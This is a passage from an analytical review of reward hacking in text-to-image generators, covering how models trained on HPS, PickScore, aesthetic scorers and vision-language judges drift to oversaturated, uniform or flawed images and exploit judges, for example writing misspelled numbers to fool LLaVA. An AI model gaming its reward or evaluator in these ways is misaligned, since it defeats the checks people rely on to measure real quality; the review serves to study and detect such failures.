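| HP | 88.5% |

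The paper's viewer test gives this some support. Viewers preferred pictures from the paper's method to those from the untrained generator 76% of the time, to those from the HPS-trained generator 74% of the time, and to those from the HP-trained generator 61% of the time. Training on HP therefore seems to have improved the pictures, while training on HPS barely did. But this is an indirect comparison of two scorers, with ten people judging. Both claims could also be true, because a more accurate scorer might fail later and still look more reliable than it is before it fails.

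One can test this prediction by having people compare pictures from successive stages of training. The prediction fails if the scorer agrees with them about as often as it did on ordinary images. A modest drop in agreement would not confirm it, since the pictures might be closer in quality than the ordinary images were. The evidence would be stronger if people consistently preferred pictures from an earlier stage while the scorer gave higher scores to those from a later one.

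### Prediction 4: patches will help and then be partly worked around

Netflix's cap on enhancement gain made VMAF harder to game, but filters could still raise the score. Training a generator on a score automatically searches for such workarounds.

Clark and colleagues' attempts to restore variety fit the prediction only partly. They first switched off random parts of the aesthetic scorer during training, hoping that no single picture would always score highest. The generator still collapsed to very similar images, even when they switched off 95% of the scorer. They then rewarded differences between pictures, measured with LPIPS. Giving this reward a large weight made the pictures more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and they could look overly stylised.

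There are now many methods to test. Liu, He and Li's summary tables list eight for limiting reward hacking in this kind of training and five for preserving variety.

The prediction is that patching a scorer helps, but that generators trained on the patched scorer find workarounds. The claim that patches help is wrong if most of them fail as the first of these did. The claim about workarounds is wrong if a patched scorer withstands training for several times as long as it took to break the original, and people find neither the old defect nor a new one in its place. Because a patch that slows all learning would also delay hacking, researchers should compare runs that improve the pictures by similar amounts.

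### Prediction 5: stronger scorers will remove known failures and reveal others

Training on LPIPS or DISTS instead of pixel error reduced blur but sometimes left noise in the images. Similarly, a vision-language judge should detect some flaws that a CLIP-based scorer misses, such as a hand with six fingers. Training a generator against that judge should then expose the flaws the judge misses.

Ba and colleagues expect a different outcome, in which accurate scorers suppress shortcuts and keep training stable. If they are right, any weaknesses in a sufficiently accurate judge may be too small to matter or impossible for a generator to reach. The older metrics can't rule this out, because none of them could recognise objects and reason about a scene as well as current vision-language models.

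The prediction is also hard to refute because "others" is vague and every generator makes some mistakes. A new failure should count only if people notice it, it grows during training, and the judge's score rises with it or at least doesn't fall. The prediction fails if the old failures return at full strength under better judges, or if people keep preferring later pictures throughout long training and no such new failure appears. The second result would be weak evidence against the prediction unless training had raised the judge's score at least as far, relative to its normal spread, as the training that made the older scorers fail.

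## How do CLIP-based and aesthetic scorers fail when generators are trained on them?

Generators trained on these scorers usually produce better pictures at first. With longer training, the pictures drift towards a look that the scorer rates highly, and they become more alike. Malformed objects remain because they barely lower the score. Researchers had reported the drift and the loss of variety by 2023, and the best evidence about malformed objects came in January 2026.

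### Early reports

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, on an aesthetic scorer from LAION, which publishes open image datasets. LAION fitted the scorer to 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals, and none asked for a drawing. As training went on, the generator's images changed from naturalistic animals to artistic drawings.

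The paper has little evidence of how badly this can go wrong, because Black and colleagues chose not to study over-optimization. Their example images come from the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, and their two examples of severe failure involved other kinds of reward. In one cross-check, they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and scored the results with the aesthetic scorer. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images, a decline they considered neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

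Clark and colleagues used the same generator and the same 45 prompts. Training on the aesthetic scorer first improved the pictures and then made them nearly identical. Training on HPSv2 made them more colourful but less photorealistic.

The loss of variety is weak evidence against the scorer. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that maximising the expected score reduces variety with any scorer. A more accurate scorer would therefore not restore variety by itself. The castle by day and by night is a small example of this loss. The argument also explains why switching off random parts of the aesthetic scorer didn't help Clark and colleagues, since that only creates a different score to maximise. The shift in colour is better evidence about the scorer, because the look changed when Clark and colleagues changed the scorer.

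The size of the score increase was also a warning. On HPSv2's own benchmark, eight generators that had not trained on it had average scores between 0.236 and 0.279. Training on HPSv2 raised one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 0.270 to 0.354. That increase is about twice the gap between the worst and best of the eight, so the new pictures probably scored well above most of the pictures HPSv2's developers had used to compare its scores with human judgments.

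Training on PickScore instead raised the HPSv2 score about a fifth as much, to 0.287. Some of the difference may be real improvement that PickScore doesn't reward. But the two scorers are so similar that training on either should produce most of the improvements people would notice.

### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared several kinds of reward on one generator. They chose Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and draw images, and trained it by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. Most of their results are for the version with one billion parameters, and they repeated the experiments on a version with seven billion. They used four rewards:

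- HPSv2, which they call HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

During training they tracked eight scores, including the ones used as rewards. Training on a single reward mostly improved its own kind of score and made other kinds worse. DeQA, in the table below, is a large model that rates image quality.

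| Trained on | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Saturated colours, striking background |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scene centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scene centred on the objects |

PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. That is surprising for HPS, given how similar it is to PickScore. The HPS run was also the least stable, and its scores collapsed soon after step 1,200.

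Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier but more moderate gains. But the pictures were still oversaturated, which Hong and colleagues attributed to HPS dominating the training. The detector did not penalize oversaturation, since an oversaturated tennis racket is as easy to detect as an ordinary one.

With all four rewards, the generators still produced malformed objects. Examples include tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call these structural artifacts and regard them as a shared blind spot of the rewards.

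### The 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images to test for the blind spot directly. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A scorer got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
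|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

Random guessing would get about 101 pairs right, almost always within 14 of that number. HPS got 108 right, which is no better than guessing. The aesthetic scorer and MANIQA did worse than guessing, so they tended to score the flawed image higher.

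MANIQA is a no-reference metric from the image-quality field, where researchers have worked for decades on detecting visible damage. Its result suggests that the field's metrics can't simply replace CLIP-based and aesthetic scorers. They mainly measure damage such as blur and noise, so they can miss a third arm if the image is sharp.

The images in a pair differ in more than the artifact, which complicates the result. If the flawed images were also busier or more colourful, their higher aesthetic scores might reflect those qualities and not the artifact. Either way, training would favour the flawed image. A cleaner test would compare an image with a copy in which only the artifact is repaired.

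Accuracy also doesn't show whether a scorer tied a pair or ranked it wrongly, which affect training differently. Grounding DINO tied on 143 pairs and ranked 46 of the other 59 correctly, so it is mostly insensitive to artifacts but not biased towards them. If every image in a GRPO group gets the same score, none has an advantage and the generator doesn't change. HPS almost never ties, so it almost always pushes the generator in some direction, and on these pairs that direction was close to random. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS gave the clean image 0.280 and the flawed one 0.299, while Grounding DINO gave both 1.0.

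ImageReward did best, although it still gave the flawed image the higher score in 62 pairs. Its training data may explain the lead. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward's annotators were experts who scored each picture for fidelity as well as for how well it matched the prompt, whereas PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices that users made on a public website. People choosing quickly between two pictures may well forgive a strange hand in the more striking one. But ImageReward also differs in design, because it uses BLIP, another image-and-text network, and combines the features of the prompt and the picture before scoring them. The test can't show whether the data or the design made the difference.

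### Did training make the pictures less realistic?

The artifacts could have been present before training, since the smaller version of Janus-Pro is a weak generator by current standards, and weak generators draw malformed objects even without reward training. Hong and colleagues also tracked the score from their own artifact detector during training, and it did not improve meaningfully under any of the four rewards. This shows that training failed to remove artifacts, but not that it added them.

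Their benchmark results are even harder to reconcile with a universal failure. WISE uses prompts that require general knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each picture for realism. EvalAlign uses another model to rate each picture's faithfulness, which includes whether objects have plausible structure. Higher scores are better on both.

| Trained on | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Faithfulness, 1B | Faithfulness, 7B |
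|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

On the smaller generator, realism rose under every reward, including the one that produced garish colours. Perhaps GPT-4o overlooks malformed objects. When Hong and colleagues added a penalty for artifacts to the HPS reward, realism rose further, to 0.58. GPT-4o may have detected the reduction in artifacts, or it may have been responding to the colours, which the penalty also toned down. Running GPT-4o on the 202 pairs would show how many artifacts it misses.

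The other possibility is that the pictures were so poor before training that almost any training helped, and the improvement outweighed the new flaws. The larger generator's results favour this explanation. It started from a much higher level, and its realism ratings fell after training on HPS and after training on the detector. So GPT-4o's ratings can reflect a decline, and they did when the generator had less room to improve.

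GPT-4o also rated the pictures for aesthetic quality. HPS training raised this score from 0.38 to 0.61 on the smaller generator and from 0.55 to 0.65 on the larger one. Training the larger generator on HPS therefore made its pictures more appealing but less realistic, which may suit a user who wants a poster.

Faithfulness barely changed under any reward, which fits the view that training mostly left artifacts as they were. The exceptions are small gains on the larger generator when the reward included the detector. Models acting as judges produced all of these numbers, and most of the differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

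### Other generators and training methods

Janus-Pro generates an image one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Most other work uses diffusion or flow-matching generators, which show some of the same behaviors.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, on HPSv2. Ordinary GRPO training clearly improved the pictures but also added what the researchers call "unnecessary or even undesired details". The main experiments used rule-based rewards, which failed in much the same way as Hong and colleagues' detector. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right objects in the right number, colour and position raised its score on that task from 0.63 to 0.95, but its held-out aesthetic, PickScore and ImageReward scores all fell, and a measure of variety dropped from 21.8 to 15.6.

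He and colleagues also show how training can magnify a small scoring mistake. Suppose that training weighs the score against a KL penalty of strength β and continues until no further improvement is possible. Then for any two pictures A and B of the same prompt,

P(A) / P(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B) × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

where P₀ is a picture's probability before training and P its probability afterwards. In the example of the bird and the scissors, the flawed image scored 0.0193 higher on HPS. If the two images were equally likely at first and β is 0.01, the trained generator will draw the flawed one e^1.93, or about seven, times as often as the clean one. The same formula makes good pictures more common wherever the scorer is right. A mostly accurate scorer can therefore improve most pictures while promoting the particular flaws it gets wrong.

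The style that training produces depends on the scorer. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, vivid, detailed images, and PickScore to dimmer, simpler ones with muted colours. Whether a scorer's bias did harm depended on the generator. One inpainting model already produced vibrant pictures, so PickScore's bias suited it, while another produced plain pictures that looked better after training on HPSv2. The follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), scored brightness, composition and colour separately and found biases in all three.

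These biases can outweigh the prompt. *Position* (2025) tested reward models with prompts that asked for deliberately unattractive pictures, and HPSv2 picked the unattractive picture over a conventional one only 70% of the time. Its successor, HPSv3, uses a large vision-language model instead of CLIP but has a similar weakness. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), HPSv3 scored a colour picture higher than a black-and-white one, although the prompt asked for black and white.

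The older scorers can still be useful as rewards. *HPSv3* (2025) trained a generator separately on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and its own new scorer, and all four improved the pictures' quality and appeal. The paper reports that the new scorer gave the most natural colours and the least reward hacking, though the scorer's developers ran the comparison themselves. They used the default settings of an existing training method, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than to a test of how the scorers break.

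### Too much contrast

The closest match to the history of VMAF is in *NormGuard* (2026), where Pan, Pang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version of the newer FLUX.2 on PickScore and on HPSv2, using three training methods across the two models. The images had over-sharpened edges, too much contrast and an unnatural white balance. Someone tuning an encoder to raise its VMAF score would also sharpen edges and increase contrast.

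Pan and colleagues link the look to the length of the generator's steps. At each step, a flow-matching generator predicts a velocity, which sets how far and in what direction to move from noise towards an image. Training on PickScore made Stable Diffusion's velocities 5% to 15% longer. If every velocity grows by a fraction δ and keeps its direction, the average squared value in the generator's internal version of the image grows by about 2δ, so velocities that are 10% longer increase it by about 20%.

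In the finished pictures, the extra energy appears as stronger variation around the average brightness. Pan and colleagues found that the variance of brightness rose by 24% in one set-up and 46% in another. If a plain contrast boost caused all of the 46% increase, it would have multiplied every difference from the average by √1.46, or about 1.21.

The evidence mostly suggests that the scorers do not reward contrast. Pan and colleagues calculated how the score would respond to slightly longer velocities on 6,400 samples. It would rise for some pictures and fall for others, with an average effect close to zero. They then penalised the extra length during training, which brought the brightness variance back towards its original level. If contrast had been raising the score, the penalty should have lowered it, but PickScore changed by only −0.003 to +0.011, compared with the 0.08 to 0.10 it had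 gained from training.

When Pan and colleagues shortened the velocities after training, PickScore hardly changed, but the HPSv2 score on Stable Diffusion fell from 0.308 to 0.300, losing about two-fifths of the gain from training. This could mean that HPSv2 rewards the longer velocities, but shortening them after training also introduced new artifacts, which could explain the drop. When they applied the penalty during training instead, the same generator scored 0.309 on HPSv2.

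The same look can appear without a scorer. Image generators commonly use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on each step. Setting it too high lengthens the velocities and makes the pictures similarly harsh. Excess contrast may therefore be a common result of steering these generators strongly toward any target. Pan and colleagues say they don't know why training lengthens the velocities.

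### Checking the first three predictions

The first prediction was that surplus score would come from whatever the scorer rewards without limit. Saturation under HPS resembles excess contrast under VIF, because both scores rise as the picture becomes gaudier. Some further evidence supports the comparison. HPSv2 scored vivid images higher in the inpainting study, and Clark and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both got more colourful pictures by training on it. The drop in realism on the larger Janus-Pro also fits the idea that the harm begins once real improvements run out.

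But the mechanism is known only for VIF, whose formula shows how much a contrast boost will raise the score. HPS has no such formula, and none of these studies gradually increased the saturation of ordinary pictures to compare HPS scores with viewers' opinions. HPS might reward colour only up to a point, and training might overshoot that point for some other reason.

Any contrast beyond the original's counts as excess for VIF, but what counts as excess for HPS depends on the prompt, and a prompt for a neon sign may justify very high saturation. Increasing saturation alone also would not have raised VIF as VMAF used it, because the old VMAF measured only brightness.

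Under PickScore, the likeness in contrast is only visual, as far as anyone can tell. On a patch with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, a contrast gain of 1.21 would raise VIF from 1 to about 1.15, but PickScore did not consistently reward the longer velocities that accompanied the same increase in contrast. The first prediction is therefore plausible but unproven for colour under HPS, and it fails for contrast under PickScore.

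The second prediction, that combining scorers would not remove defects they all overlook, held up better. Malformed objects survived training on HPS and Grounding DINO together because, on the 202 pairs, one scorer was close to chance and the other usually gave both images the same score. Hong and colleagues also tested T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines four rewards. It left faithfulness almost unchanged on the smaller generator, at 0.77, and raised it slightly on the larger one, from 0.87 to 0.91. The larger gains came only when they added a penalty for artifacts.

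This confirms the prediction only weakly, because the prediction concerned defects that training on a single scorer brings out, and the artifacts were probably there before training. Saturation is better evidence in that respect, because HPS training produced it. The detector did not respond to it, and it remained under the combination.

Combining scorers can still remove defects on which they disagree. Both inpainting papers report that averaging the choices of several reward models reduced hacking. This is consistent with the prediction, since one would expect averaging to help when one scorer favours vivid colours and another favours muted ones.

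The third prediction was that a scorer's agreement with people on existing images would overstate its reliability once generators were trained on it. HPS agreed with human choices 72.9% of the time in Ba and colleagues' comparison, but it was right on only 53% of Hong and colleagues' pairs. ImageReward agreed with human choices less often, 65.3% of the time in its developers' own test, but it was better at rejecting artifacts, with 68% of Hong and colleagues' pairs right. The tests used different images, and the 202 pairs cover a single kind of defect. The results show only that agreement with people on ordinary images is a poor guide to how well a scorer rejects that defect, which is a narrower claim than the prediction.

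The larger Janus-Pro comes closer to testing the prediction. Training on HPS lowered GPT-4o's ratings of its pictures for realism, which is the sort of divergence the prediction describes, but raised them for attractiveness. Settling the question would take human viewers, because Hong et al., He et al. and Pan et al. all used other models to judge their trained generators, and their results could leave out defects that those models don't detect.

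## Are large vision-language judges harder to game?

In tests on finished images, vision-language judges usually agree with people more often than CLIP-based scorers do. Teams at ByteDance and Alibaba have also trained generators on such judges, and human evaluators rated the results higher. But a judge with 27 billion parameters did no better overall than PickScore when researchers used it as the main reward for two recent generators. Generators have also learned to game these judges in ways that a sharpening filter couldn't.

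### Turning an answer into a number

A vision-language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers can turn this output into a score in several ways, and their choice affects which defects can change the score.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows the judge two pictures for the same prompt, asks whether the second is better, and uses the probability of "yes" as the reward. During training, the judge compares each new picture with a strong reference, chosen from up to 16 that the generator made beforehand for that prompt.

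A judge can also write out a score, such as "4". Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, object that this loses detail, because a picture slightly below 4 and one slightly above it both get "4". They instead average over all the scores the judge might have written:

score = Σ s × q(s)

where q(s) is the probability of the score s. Suppose that for one picture the judge gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is 0.9 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.8. For a second picture the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the average is 4.2. If the judge wrote its most probable answer, both would get "4". In a GRPO group of just these two pictures, the written scores would give neither an advantage, while the averages would give −1 and 1. The finer score has a cost, though, since GRPO also magnifies trivial differences.

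Checklists replace one broad question with many narrow ones. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break each prompt into an average of about 18 yes/no questions. A vision-language judge answers them, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. If the answer to one question is "no", the questions that depend on it also count as "no". One prompt asks for a colouring page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Three of its 16 questions are about the skulls: whether there are any, whether they are tiny, and whether they belong to the mandala. A picture without skulls therefore scores at most 13/16, or 0.81. A badly drawn skull may not lower the score, because no question covers how well it is drawn.

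Ban and colleagues also built a preference judge that doesn't answer in words. They added an output layer to a 27-billion-parameter model and trained it on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where people choose between the outputs of AI models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prefer this kind of layer because it can learn directly from choices between two images (*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2025). Training a judge to answer "good" or "bad" requires those labels, which may not exist for two images of similar quality.

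The order in which a judge sees two pictures can affect its answer. Ban and colleagues evaluate their trained generators by asking a judge about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and counting contradictory answers as half a win.

### Agreement on finished pictures

The lead that vision-language judges hold depends on how the test is scored. MJ-Bench, a public test of image judges, includes a section on how well pictures match prompts. Two versions of Zhou and colleagues' judge were right 66.1% and 67.5% of the time on that section, compared with 58.8% for PickScore and 47.3% for HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2. But these figures count ties, and without ties HPSv2.1 was right 70.1% of the time, more often than any other model in the comparison, including GPT-4o.

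MJ-Bench also tests whether scorers can detect artifacts. With ties excluded, HPSv2.1 got 93.5% of those pairs right and the aesthetic scorer 92.5%. Yet on Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, HPS was close to chance and the aesthetic scorer was worse. GPT-4o got 98.7% on MJ-Bench, but this is weak evidence that it would notice the malformed objects Janus-Pro draws.

Jin and colleagues tested their judges on their own collection of human ratings. A model with 27 billion parameters agreed with people on 74.4% of pairs before training as a judge and 89.6% afterwards. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 65.6% to 88.6% after learning to reproduce the larger judge's score probabilities without writing out any reasoning. The small trained judge was far more accurate than the large untrained one. Most of the remaining mistakes were on close pairs. When the human ratings differed by more than half a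 point on a five-point scale, both judges were right at least 98% of the time.

### ByteDance's larger judges

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance built judges of five sizes and used each to train two generators with ReFL. People then checked whether the pictures showed the key elements of 240 prompts, scoring them out of 100. The accuracy columns show how often each judge chose the picture that people preferred, first on pairs held out from its training collection and then on pairs from public collections.

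| Judge's parameters | Accuracy, own collection | Accuracy, public collections | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Seedream, ByteDance's own generator, gained 10.7 points when trained with the largest judge and only 0.8 with the smallest. People rated the pictures after training, so these gains are better evidence of how well a judge works as a training objective than its accuracy on finished pictures. The two measures can rank judges differently. The 4-billion-parameter judge was less accurate than the 2-billion one on the researchers' own collection, but Seedream scored 4.2 points higher after training with it.

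Wu and colleagues also claim to have resolved reward hacking, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They measured how much the rewards varied late in training. The rewards became nearly uniform with the small judges but kept varying with the largest. They take uniform rewards as a sign that the generator has settled on a few kinds of high-scoring picture, and varied rewards as a sign that it is still exploring.

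But uniform rewards aren't necessarily a sign of hacking. A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 could come from three excellent pictures or from three that exploit the same flaw in the judge. Varied rewards don't rule out hacking either, since a generator might fool the judge on half of its prompts and fail on the rest. To show that large judges resist hacking, researchers would have to search the pictures for exploits and directly measure how varied the pictures are. The human ratings aren't a substitute, because they covered only how well each picture matched its prompt, which the judge also scored. An overly smooth picture, or one with a malformed hand, could still get full marks.

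*PromptEcho* (2026) also found that a larger judge helped. With the same training data and settings, the generator trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge had a net win rate of 26.8 percentage points, against 18.3 with an 8-billion-parameter judge. Larger judges therefore seem to produce better generators for the same amount of training, but both sizes could still fail with longer training.

### Z-Reward and a blind comparison

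Jin and colleagues trained a generator for 10,000 iterations using scores from their small judge, which rates prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility separately. All four scores rose during training. The realism and aesthetics scores rose faster at first, while the other two rose more gradually.

Professional annotators then compared the trained generator with its starting version on 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The trained version's win rate was 41.3 percentage points higher than its loss rate. If the annotators had called a fifth of the pairs equal, for example, it would have won about 61% and lost about 19%.

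The Z-Reward result is the best evidence in favour of vision-language judges. Training backpropagated through the judge, which should expose its weaknesses quickly, and people compared the results. But they compared the trained generator only with its starting version, so they might have liked a version from halfway through training even more. The study also didn't train a generator for equally long on an older scorer, so it doesn't show that Z-Reward is harder to game than HPSv2 or PickScore.

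If the judge is harder to game, its separate scores may be part of the reason. A generator can't raise its plausibility score just by adding gloss, as long as the judge can tell gloss from plausibility.

### Eight turtles and a misspelled number

Black and colleagues reported an early exploit of a vision-language judge in 2023. They trained a generator on prompts that specified a number of animals and used LLaVA to reward it. The generator learned to add text to the picture that LLaVA interpreted as the specified number. In the paper's example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

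This is a real exploit, although the generated text only loosely resembles the correct number, and Black and colleagues don't report how often the trick appeared. The weakness wasn't entirely new. They call the trick a typographic attack, a term from earlier work on CLIP, and LLaVA receives its images through a CLIP encoder.

Newer judges may have largely fixed this problem. After training with RewardDance, Seedream's counting score on GenEval rose from 0.67 to 0.88 and FLUX.1-dev's from 0.74 to 0.83. GenEval counts objects with a detector and gives no credit for a number written in the picture, so those generators had learned to draw the right number of objects more often.

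### Garbled text on a napkin

Unwanted text appeared again in 2026, even though the judges were much stronger. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter generator, on a combination of their preference judge, the checklist and a second checklist for unwanted additions. They examined 205 failures of the best version and found two recurring problems. One was garbled or unrequested text, such as strings of nonsense on a napkin when the prompt had asked for no text. The other was a drift towards photorealism, even when the prompt asked for the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow.

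Ban and colleagues conclude that some reward models encourage garbled text, but they don't explain why. The text in the turtle picture helped satisfy the prompt as LLaVA interpreted it, but the text on the napkin didn't. Perhaps the Arena voters tended to like designs with text, and the preference judge learned to reward text whether or not it was legible.

Training may also have amplified a weakness that FLUX.2 already had. In their instructions for rewriting prompts, its developers warn that the model produces gibberish on signs and labels unless the prompt supplies the words. Ban and colleagues don't report how common garbled text was before and after training. They found no clear exploits when they gave similar training to Ideogram 4, a generator known for its typography. But training could damage its ability to render text, so they added a separate reward for text rendering.

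Another team guarded against unwanted text from the start. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained with four vision-language judges, one of which penalises any visible text when the prompt is labelled as one where text doesn't belong in the picture.

Checklists can produce a different kind of excess. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on a preference reward and a checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such training rewards extra objects that make the requested things easier to recognise. The wooden horse would pass the check "Is there a toy?" even if the shapes in the steam did not.

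### Training on a single judge

Ban and colleagues also trained generators on the preference judge without the checklists, and separately on PickScore. They kept the best of five saved versions from each run. Two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, then compared that version's pictures with those of the untrained generator. A win rate of 50% means no overall change.

| Reward | FLUX.2, Gemini | FLUX.2, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram 4, Gemini | Ideogram 4, GPT-5.4 |
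|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter preference judge | 50.7% | 41.7% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% | 33.4% | 40.3% |

PickScore did better in three of the four comparisons, although it is a much smaller model trained on about a tenth as many human choices. In the Ideogram runs, both rows also included the reward for rendering text.

The FLUX.2 run on the preference judge followed the usual course of reward hacking. The judge's score kept rising, while the win rate soon levelled off and then fell. Gemini rated the trained generator's pictures at least as attractive as the original's but less and less faithful to the prompts. Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single overall score, which lets a gain in attractiveness make up for a missing object.

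Wu and colleagues would probably blame the output layer, because they argue that judges that score with one are easier to hack than judges that answer "yes" or "no". But their own results suggest the design matters only a little. At 8 billion parameters, switching from an output layer to the probability of "yes" raised the human rating of FLUX.1-dev from 70.8 to 71.6 and of Seedream from 80.7 to 81.0.

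Training FLUX.2 on the checklist alone also made it worse. The trained model won about 37% of comparisons with the original, with either Gemini or GPT-5.4 as the judge. It lost fine detail and sometimes the style or scenery specified in the prompt.

These results are limited because each set-up had only one run, and models rather than people made the comparisons. The two models disagreed about which reward was better for FLUX.2, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what people would say. Equal numbers of training steps also may not have pushed the generators equally far. The *HPSv3* developers' own comparison instead favoured the vision-language scorer.

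After Ban and colleagues combined their judges and added several countermeasures, human voters on Arena rated the final FLUX.2 69 points higher than the original, enough to win about 60% of direct comparisons. The 27-billion-parameter judge was therefore useful as part of a larger system, even though it was a poor objective on its own.

Hacking is easier to identify in robotics, where a program can check success exactly. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which a vision-language model decided whether a robot had succeeded. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026), Wang, Pang and colleagues found that several kinds of judge were highly vulnerable to deliberate attempts to inflate the scores they gave,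 though ordinary training may never find the same weaknesses.

### Defects that don't change the score

A judge can also miss a defect by giving good and bad pictures the same score. UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge that writes out its scores, gave tied scores on 92 of the 202 artifact pairs. It was right on 86 of the other 110, so its main problem seems to be coarse scoring.

Using probabilities doesn't always fix this. ORM also gets its score from token probabilities, yet it tied on 149 pairs, and in some of Hong and colleagues' examples it gave both pictures exactly 1.0. ORM judges whether a picture matches its prompt, and a tennis racket with an impossible shape may still count as a tennis racket. For this defect, the judge's question mattered more than its size. Hong and colleagues' own judge has only 7 billion parameters, but it is asked about artifacts, and it tied on just two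 pairs and preferred the clean picture in 161.

When a judge ties on a pair, any second reward that slightly favours the flawed picture decides what the generator learns.

### Checking the fifth prediction

The fifth prediction was that stronger scorers would remove known failures and reveal others. The evidence for the first part is mixed. RewardDance improved counting, and Z-Reward produced pictures that people preferred. But training on Ban and colleagues' preference judge, which has 27 billion parameters and draws on millions of human votes, led to much the same failure as training on HPS. The pictures became more generically attractive but left out things the prompt had asked for. The judges in RewardDance and Z-Reward scored the match to the prompt directly, which may explain the difference better than size does.

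The second part has more support. The misspelled number, the text on the napkin and the wooden horse are all visible defects that appeared in training with vision-language judges, and none resembles the excess contrast that inflated VMAF scores. But none fully passes the test for a new failure, because the defect must also grow during training while the judge's score rises or holds steady, and no one has published that measurement for any of the three. The turtle images also date from 2023, so they can support the prediction only in hindsight.

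Z-Reward is the main evidence against the second part, because its generator trained for 10,000 iterations and people preferred the result. Jin and colleagues report no new failure, but they don't describe looking for one. Ban and colleagues found the garbled text by examining pictures that had lost to the original generator's, and their best version at that stage still won 64% of its comparisons, as judged by Gemini. A generator can therefore improve on average while learning a new exploit, and an overall win rate like Z-Reward's would not reveal it.

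## Which ways of detecting a gamed score carried over?

Engineers had four main ways to detect a gamed metric. They could compare it with a second score, measure simple properties such as contrast, deliberately push the score to its limits, or show the finished pictures to people. All four also work on reward models, with some limitations. A second score is the easiest check to add, but it can share the flaw it is meant to detect. Human viewers are the most trustworthy check, but several recent studies didn't use them.

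### Checking with a second score

Checking a score against a second metric exposes gaming only if the second metric responds to the particular trick, and this check had a mixed record with video metrics. Comparing VMAF with its NEG variant exposed libaom's VMAF mode, but SSIM barely changed when the Moscow group sharpened a video to raise its VMAF.

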